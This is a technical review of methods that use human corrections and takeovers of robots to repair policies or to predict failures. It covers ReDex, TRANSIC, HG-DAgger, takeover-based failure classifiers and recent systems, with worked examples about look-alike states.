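Developers can use people's corrections of a robot to predict where it will fail or to change how it acts. Ramakrishnan and colleagues prefer prediction when states that look the same to the robot need different actions. A policy that receives only "large white vehicle" has to treat the ambulance and the white car alike, so retraining can only shift its mistakes from one to the other. A predictor can instead trigger a request for help from someone who can tell the vehicles apart.

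With the invented Q-values used earlier, driving on in front of an ambulance loses 47 and pulling over for an ordinary car loses 3. If a share p of large white vehicles are ambulances, a car that always drives on loses 47p per encounter on average, and one that always pulls over loses 3(1 − p). A car that always asks loses 0.5 per encounter, the penalty for the question.

| Share of ambulances | Always drive on | Always pull over | Always ask |
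|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.24 | 2.99 | 0.5 |
| 2% | 0.94 | 2.94 | 0.5 |
| 30% | 14.1 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 42.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Asking gives the lowest loss when p is between about 1.1% and 83%. Picking randomly between the two actions does no better, since the average loss lies between their individual losses.

These figures assume that someone is always there to answer and answers correctly, while a repaired policy needs nobody after training. Repair can also remove a blind spot if the correction data include readings from a sensor that tells the look-alike states apart, such as a microphone that picks up the siren. Many robot failures don't involve look-alike states at all. For example, a robot finger that lets go too early may only need better timing.

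### Adding touch to a robot hand

In *ReDex*, Li, Tabatabaee and colleagues (2026) repaired a simulator-trained policy for a five-fingered robot hand and added touch sensing. The original policy received only the recent positions of the hand's joints and its own previous commands. It had no direct measure of how hard a fingertip was pressing, so a firm grip and a slipping one could produce very similar inputs. The inputs may still have differed, because the gap between a commanded position and the actual one gives some hint of force.

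The robot hand had to flip an object by 90 degrees or turn a screwdriver through a full circle. When a finger moved incorrectly, an operator selected it on a keyboard, which made the finger yield to pressure, and then moved it by hand. The policy kept control of the other fingers, and sensors recorded the force at each fingertip.

A finger's recorded position shows where the operator put it but not how hard it should press. The hand's controller presses harder the further its target lies beyond the surface it is touching, so Li and colleagues moved the targets accordingly:

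target = q + K⁻¹τ

Here q is the measured joint position, τ is the joint torque that corresponds to the measured fingertip force, and K is a chosen stiffness. In an invented example, a torque of 0.1 newton-metres and a stiffness of 2 newton-metres per radian move the target by 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees. A new policy, which receives joint positions and fingertip forces, then learned to copy the corrected runs.

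Li and colleagues trained on 30 successful corrected runs for each object to flip and 10 for each screwdriver. They then tested each policy 25 times per object without human help.

| Task | Simulator policy | Repaired policy |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a cuboid | 4 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| Flip a cellphone | 3 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Turn a screwdriver (average progress over three sizes) | 26.0% | 95.3% |

For the cuboid, a person guided the hand for a total of 2.4 minutes across the 30 runs, compared with 13.2 minutes when a person guided it through the whole task. Neither figure includes failed attempts or the time needed to reset the object.

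It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the sense of touch. In a separate test with the cuboid, a policy that copied only the corrected motion succeeded in 4 of 10 trials. Adding force readings to its input raised this to 6. The full method, which also used force-based targets and smoother transitions in and out of corrections, succeeded in 9. The difference between 4 and 6 successes could easily be chance. Even the gap between 4 and 9 would appear about 6% of the time if the two versions were equally good. Li and colleagues did observe that, without force readings, the policy often stalled halfway through a flip. Touch therefore probably helped, although learning a better motion probably did too.

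The study measured task performance and human guidance time, but it didn't test failure prediction, and the repaired policy doesn't ask for help.

### Learning when to apply a correction

An earlier system kept the simulator policy and learned a separate correction to add to it. In *TRANSIC*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a robot arm in a simulator to do four steps of furniture assembly. The arm sensed the scene as a point cloud, a set of points on the surfaces of objects. An operator watched the real arm and took over by remote control when it behaved abnormally. From these takeovers, one part of the system learned how the operator changed the arm's position, and another, called a gate, learned when to apply such a change.

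The gate resembles a blind-spot predictor because it learns to predict, from the robot's observations, when a person would step in. But when it detects such a situation, the robot applies a learned correction instead of asking for help. If the right correction depends on a feature the robot can't observe, the robot will still sometimes apply the wrong one.

The operator gave 62 corrections for stabilising a part, 434 for reaching and grasping, 489 for inserting and 58 for screwing. On average, the arm succeeded in 81% of its trials with the learned gate and 82% when a person decided when to apply the learned correction, a difference of one trial in 80. The gate was therefore good enough for these tasks, though it may have applied the correction at different moments than the person did.

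Jiang and colleagues also deliberately created five differences between the simulator and the real world, and the system succeeded in 77% of trials on average. One difference was an error in perception, and the others involved the controller, the robot's body, the physics and the shapes of objects. An error in perception distorts what the robot senses rather than leaving a feature out, so this experiment doesn't isolate the kind of blind spot that an unseen ambulance causes.

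A gate can also fail when corrections are scarce. Li and colleagues trained a gated method of this type on their own data from the robot hand. The resulting policy flipped the cuboid in only 3 of 25 trials, one fewer than the uncorrected policy. The gate rarely switched on, even after they gave the corrections more weight in training. They attribute this partly to the small number of corrections and how seldom they occurred. A blind-spot predictor can have the same problem when most of its labels are 0.

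### A risk threshold from takeovers

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, used takeovers both to improve a driving policy and to estimate where it was unsafe. As in the blind-spot setting, the human expert sees the full state and the learner receives only an observation. The learner is a group of neural networks that each propose an action, and its "doubt" measures how much the proposals differ. The system records the doubt each time the expert takes over. The risk threshold is the average of the last quarter of these records, because later takeovers come from a policy closer to the final one.

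The car had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. It received its own position, direction and speed, and its distances to the lane edges and the nearest obstacles. Training began with 10,000 of the expert's actions and added up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, Kelly and colleagues started the trained policy in states where its doubt was either below or above the threshold. The car had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre when started below the threshold, compared with 7.5 when started above it.

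They also trained policies on a real car, with simulated obstacles shown to the expert on a display. On maps of 40 random obstacle layouts, the learned threshold was close to the best possible for separating open road from obstacles and the roadside. The driving tests on the real car were too short to provide much evidence about safety.

This is good evidence that disagreement between the networks can reveal unfamiliar situations, but states that look alike still produce the same doubt. The takeovers set the threshold and also add training data. Retraining on that data can change the doubt, but it can't make the doubt higher for the ambulance than for the white car. Suppose the last four takeovers happen at doubts of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.1, and the last one is for an ambulance. The threshold is then 0.7, so the car still gets no warning about the next ambulance unless retraining raises the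 doubt for large white vehicles above 0.7. The car gets more warnings in other situations, because the threshold would have been 0.9 without the ambulance. A blind-spot predictor would instead use the ambulance takeover to label the observation where it happened.

### Labelling the moments before a takeover

Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, came closer to this by training a failure classifier on the takeovers themselves. Their robot arm used camera images and readings of its own position. The classifier learned three classes: normal operation, the states just before a takeover (which counted as failures), and the states during the takeover. Liu and colleagues separated the last two because they often looked similar, and found that this made the classifier more accurate.

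While the arm works, the system predicts many possible versions of the arm's next ten steps. It calls the operator if the predicted states are unlike those in the original demonstrations, or if the classifier repeatedly predicts failure. An operator had to watch a full round of work to collect the first labels.

Unlike most robot studies, this one tested how well the system predicted takeovers. The score was the number of steps that both the system and the operator marked as failures, divided by the number that either marked. If an operator marks steps 40 to 59 and the system marks steps 50 to 69, they share 10 steps out of 30, for a score of 0.33. On real tasks, the system scored 0.205 for packing coffee pods and 0.255 for assembling gears, while the best alternatives scored 0.103 and 0.197. If the system's scores were calculated by pooling all steps, they would correspond to F1 scores of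 about 0.34 and 0.41.

Even this modest accuracy seems to have been useful. With the operator helping on request, the arm succeeded in 92.5% of coffee-pod trials and 82.9% of gear trials in the third round. An earlier method that asks for help in unfamiliar or risky states reached 57.5% and 70.0% with about the same number of interventions. But each task had only one operator, so the classifier may have partly learned that person's habits.

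The classifier can also go out of date, because changing the policy changes where the robot fails. A later system for groups of robots, described in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024), therefore retrains its failure predictors along with the policy after each round.

Researchers disagree about how to label the steps around a takeover. *DUO Policy* (2026), a method for precise manipulation, labels each step 1 if the operator is in control and 0 otherwise. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, which gives the robot a negative reward when a takeover begins.

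| Method | Steps just before the takeover | The takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Ramakrishnan and colleagues | 0, acceptable | 1 for the action the teacher stops |
| Liu and colleagues | Failure | A separate class |
| *DUO Policy* | 0 | 1 until the operator returns control |
| RLIF | No penalty | Negative reward when it begins |

The right choice depends on how the failure develops. If an ambulance comes around a corner and the driver takes the wheel at once, the steps before the takeover were acceptable and shouldn't be labeled as failures. But when a gripper slowly drifts away from a hole, the mistake begins before the operator reacts, so it is wrong to label the steps just before the correction 0 (acceptable).

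The timing of a takeover also depends on who is supervising. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) found that novices stepped in early, while more experienced operators waited until the robot met an obstacle. Suppose a robot would make a wrong turn at step 50, and a method labels the ten steps before each takeover as failures. If a novice takes over at step 45, the method labels steps 35 to 44, which were all harmless. If an experienced operator waits until step 65, the method labels steps 55 to 64 and misses the turn itself.

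It is also hard to predict when people will intervene. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested three models on new data from people supervising a simulated robot. The best model, based on stalled progress, predicted 61% of interventions, but fewer than one in five of its predictions was right. A model based on the value of the robot's action predicted 45% of interventions, and about one in nine of its predictions was right.

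*ReAP* (2026) avoids the problem by learning from whole runs that succeed or fail. Each step of a successful run gets a risk of 0, and the risk in a failed run rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. These labels don't depend on a supervisor's reactions, but the robot has to be allowed to fail. The halfway point of every failed run also gets the same risk, whether the mistake came earlier or later.

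### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Recent systems need fewer corrections, but they mostly use them to make the robot succeed. After simulations, Korkmaz and Bıyık used a real robot arm to test their model of when people intervene. The robot had to put an octagonal block through a matching hole, using a webcam image and the position of its gripper. Its starting policy had learned from 120 human demonstrations but couldn't complete the task. After four rounds of three supervised runs each, the robot succeeded 80% of the time.

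Ten people then supervised the same arm, taking over in about 30–40% of steps. The model predicted their interventions better than a standard neural network or always predicting no intervention. This supports the model's account of people's choices more directly than the simulations could. But the model uses only the current state, so it can't represent a person who waits to see whether the robot recovers. It also assumes that people know what the robot will do, which is least likely to be true at a blind spot.

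*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaced many human takeovers with automatic ones. The system estimates how well the task is going from camera images and steps in when progress stalls for some time. It then steers the robot towards a good state saved from an earlier intervention. Across five tasks on a real robot arm, it succeeded 88% of the time on average, compared with 81% for a method that relied on human takeovers. The share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%.

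In a later version, Lin and colleagues let the robot learn when to use its own policy and when to use automatic help. They reported 89.67% success with people in control for 0.77% of steps. A low intervention rate means that the robot needs less help to complete these tasks, but it may still have many blind spots. An automatic helper that uses the robot's sensors can't reveal a feature those sensors miss, but a person might.

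In *OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026), the operator explains each takeover in words, for example that the mug must stay upright. A vision-language model turns the explanation and the recorded movements into a rule that specifies when the correction applies and how to score a violation. The rule triggers when the score reaches a threshold, which is the lowest score in the steps just before the takeovers, counting only steps where the rule applies. The rule therefore reacts to every recorded takeover, but one needlessly early takeover can set the threshold so low that the rule reacts too often. The rule then chooses among actions that the robot's original policy proposes.

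With three to six corrections for each real task, the robot completed 61.0% of the stages on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. In simulation, Bahety and colleagues tested whether a rule learned from a single takeover would recognise the same danger in ten new scenes. They steered the robot towards a coffee machine's steam handle in each scene, and the rule reacted every time. With only ten trials, the true detection rate could still be as low as about 74%. Every trial contained the danger, so the test doesn't show how often the rule would react needlessly.

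An explanation can refer to a feature that the robot's policy ignored, as long as the system can find it in the camera images and depth measurements. Bahety and colleagues note that their rules don't directly represent contact forces or physical properties the robot can't observe. For example, if an operator stopped the robot because a mug was full, but the camera couldn't see inside it, the rule couldn't distinguish a full mug from an empty one.

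Other recent monitors don't use human takeovers, and some rely on signals that look-alike states wouldn't produce. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a monitor that raises an alarm only if the observation is unfamiliar and the robot's proposed actions are uncertain. The monitor predicted 91% of failures in its tests. If an ambulance looked to the robot like a familiar white car, neither condition would hold, so the 91% can't be assumed to apply to blind spots caused by missing features.

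Even a correct alarm is useful only if the intervention that follows helps. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates whether acting on a monitor's alarms reduces the expected cost of completing a task, because an intervention can save a failing run or disrupt one that would have succeeded.

### Isolating a missing feature

To show that a missing feature caused a failure, researchers would need to find states that give the robot the same observation, show that its action fails in only some of them, and identify what distinguishes those from the rest. None of these robot experiments does all three. Success rates can't replace this test, because a robot may succeed more often by learning a smoother movement while still confusing the same states.

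Detailed records would make the test easier. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends recording what triggered a takeover, the action the robot carried out during it, and the action the robot proposed, which is needed to assign a blind-spot label.

The recordings from the ReDex hand contain the joint positions available to the original policy, its commands, the fingertip forces it couldn't sense, and when the operator guided each finger. Researchers could train one predictor of the next correction on joint positions and another on both joint positions and forces. If the second did much better, that would suggest the policy was failing partly because it couldn't sense contact. The first would show how well the hand could predict those failures from what it could already sense. Both predictors would have to use only steps before the operator touched the hand, because the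 operator's push changes the positions and forces. Researchers would also need recordings of failed runs, which Li and colleagues left out of their training data.
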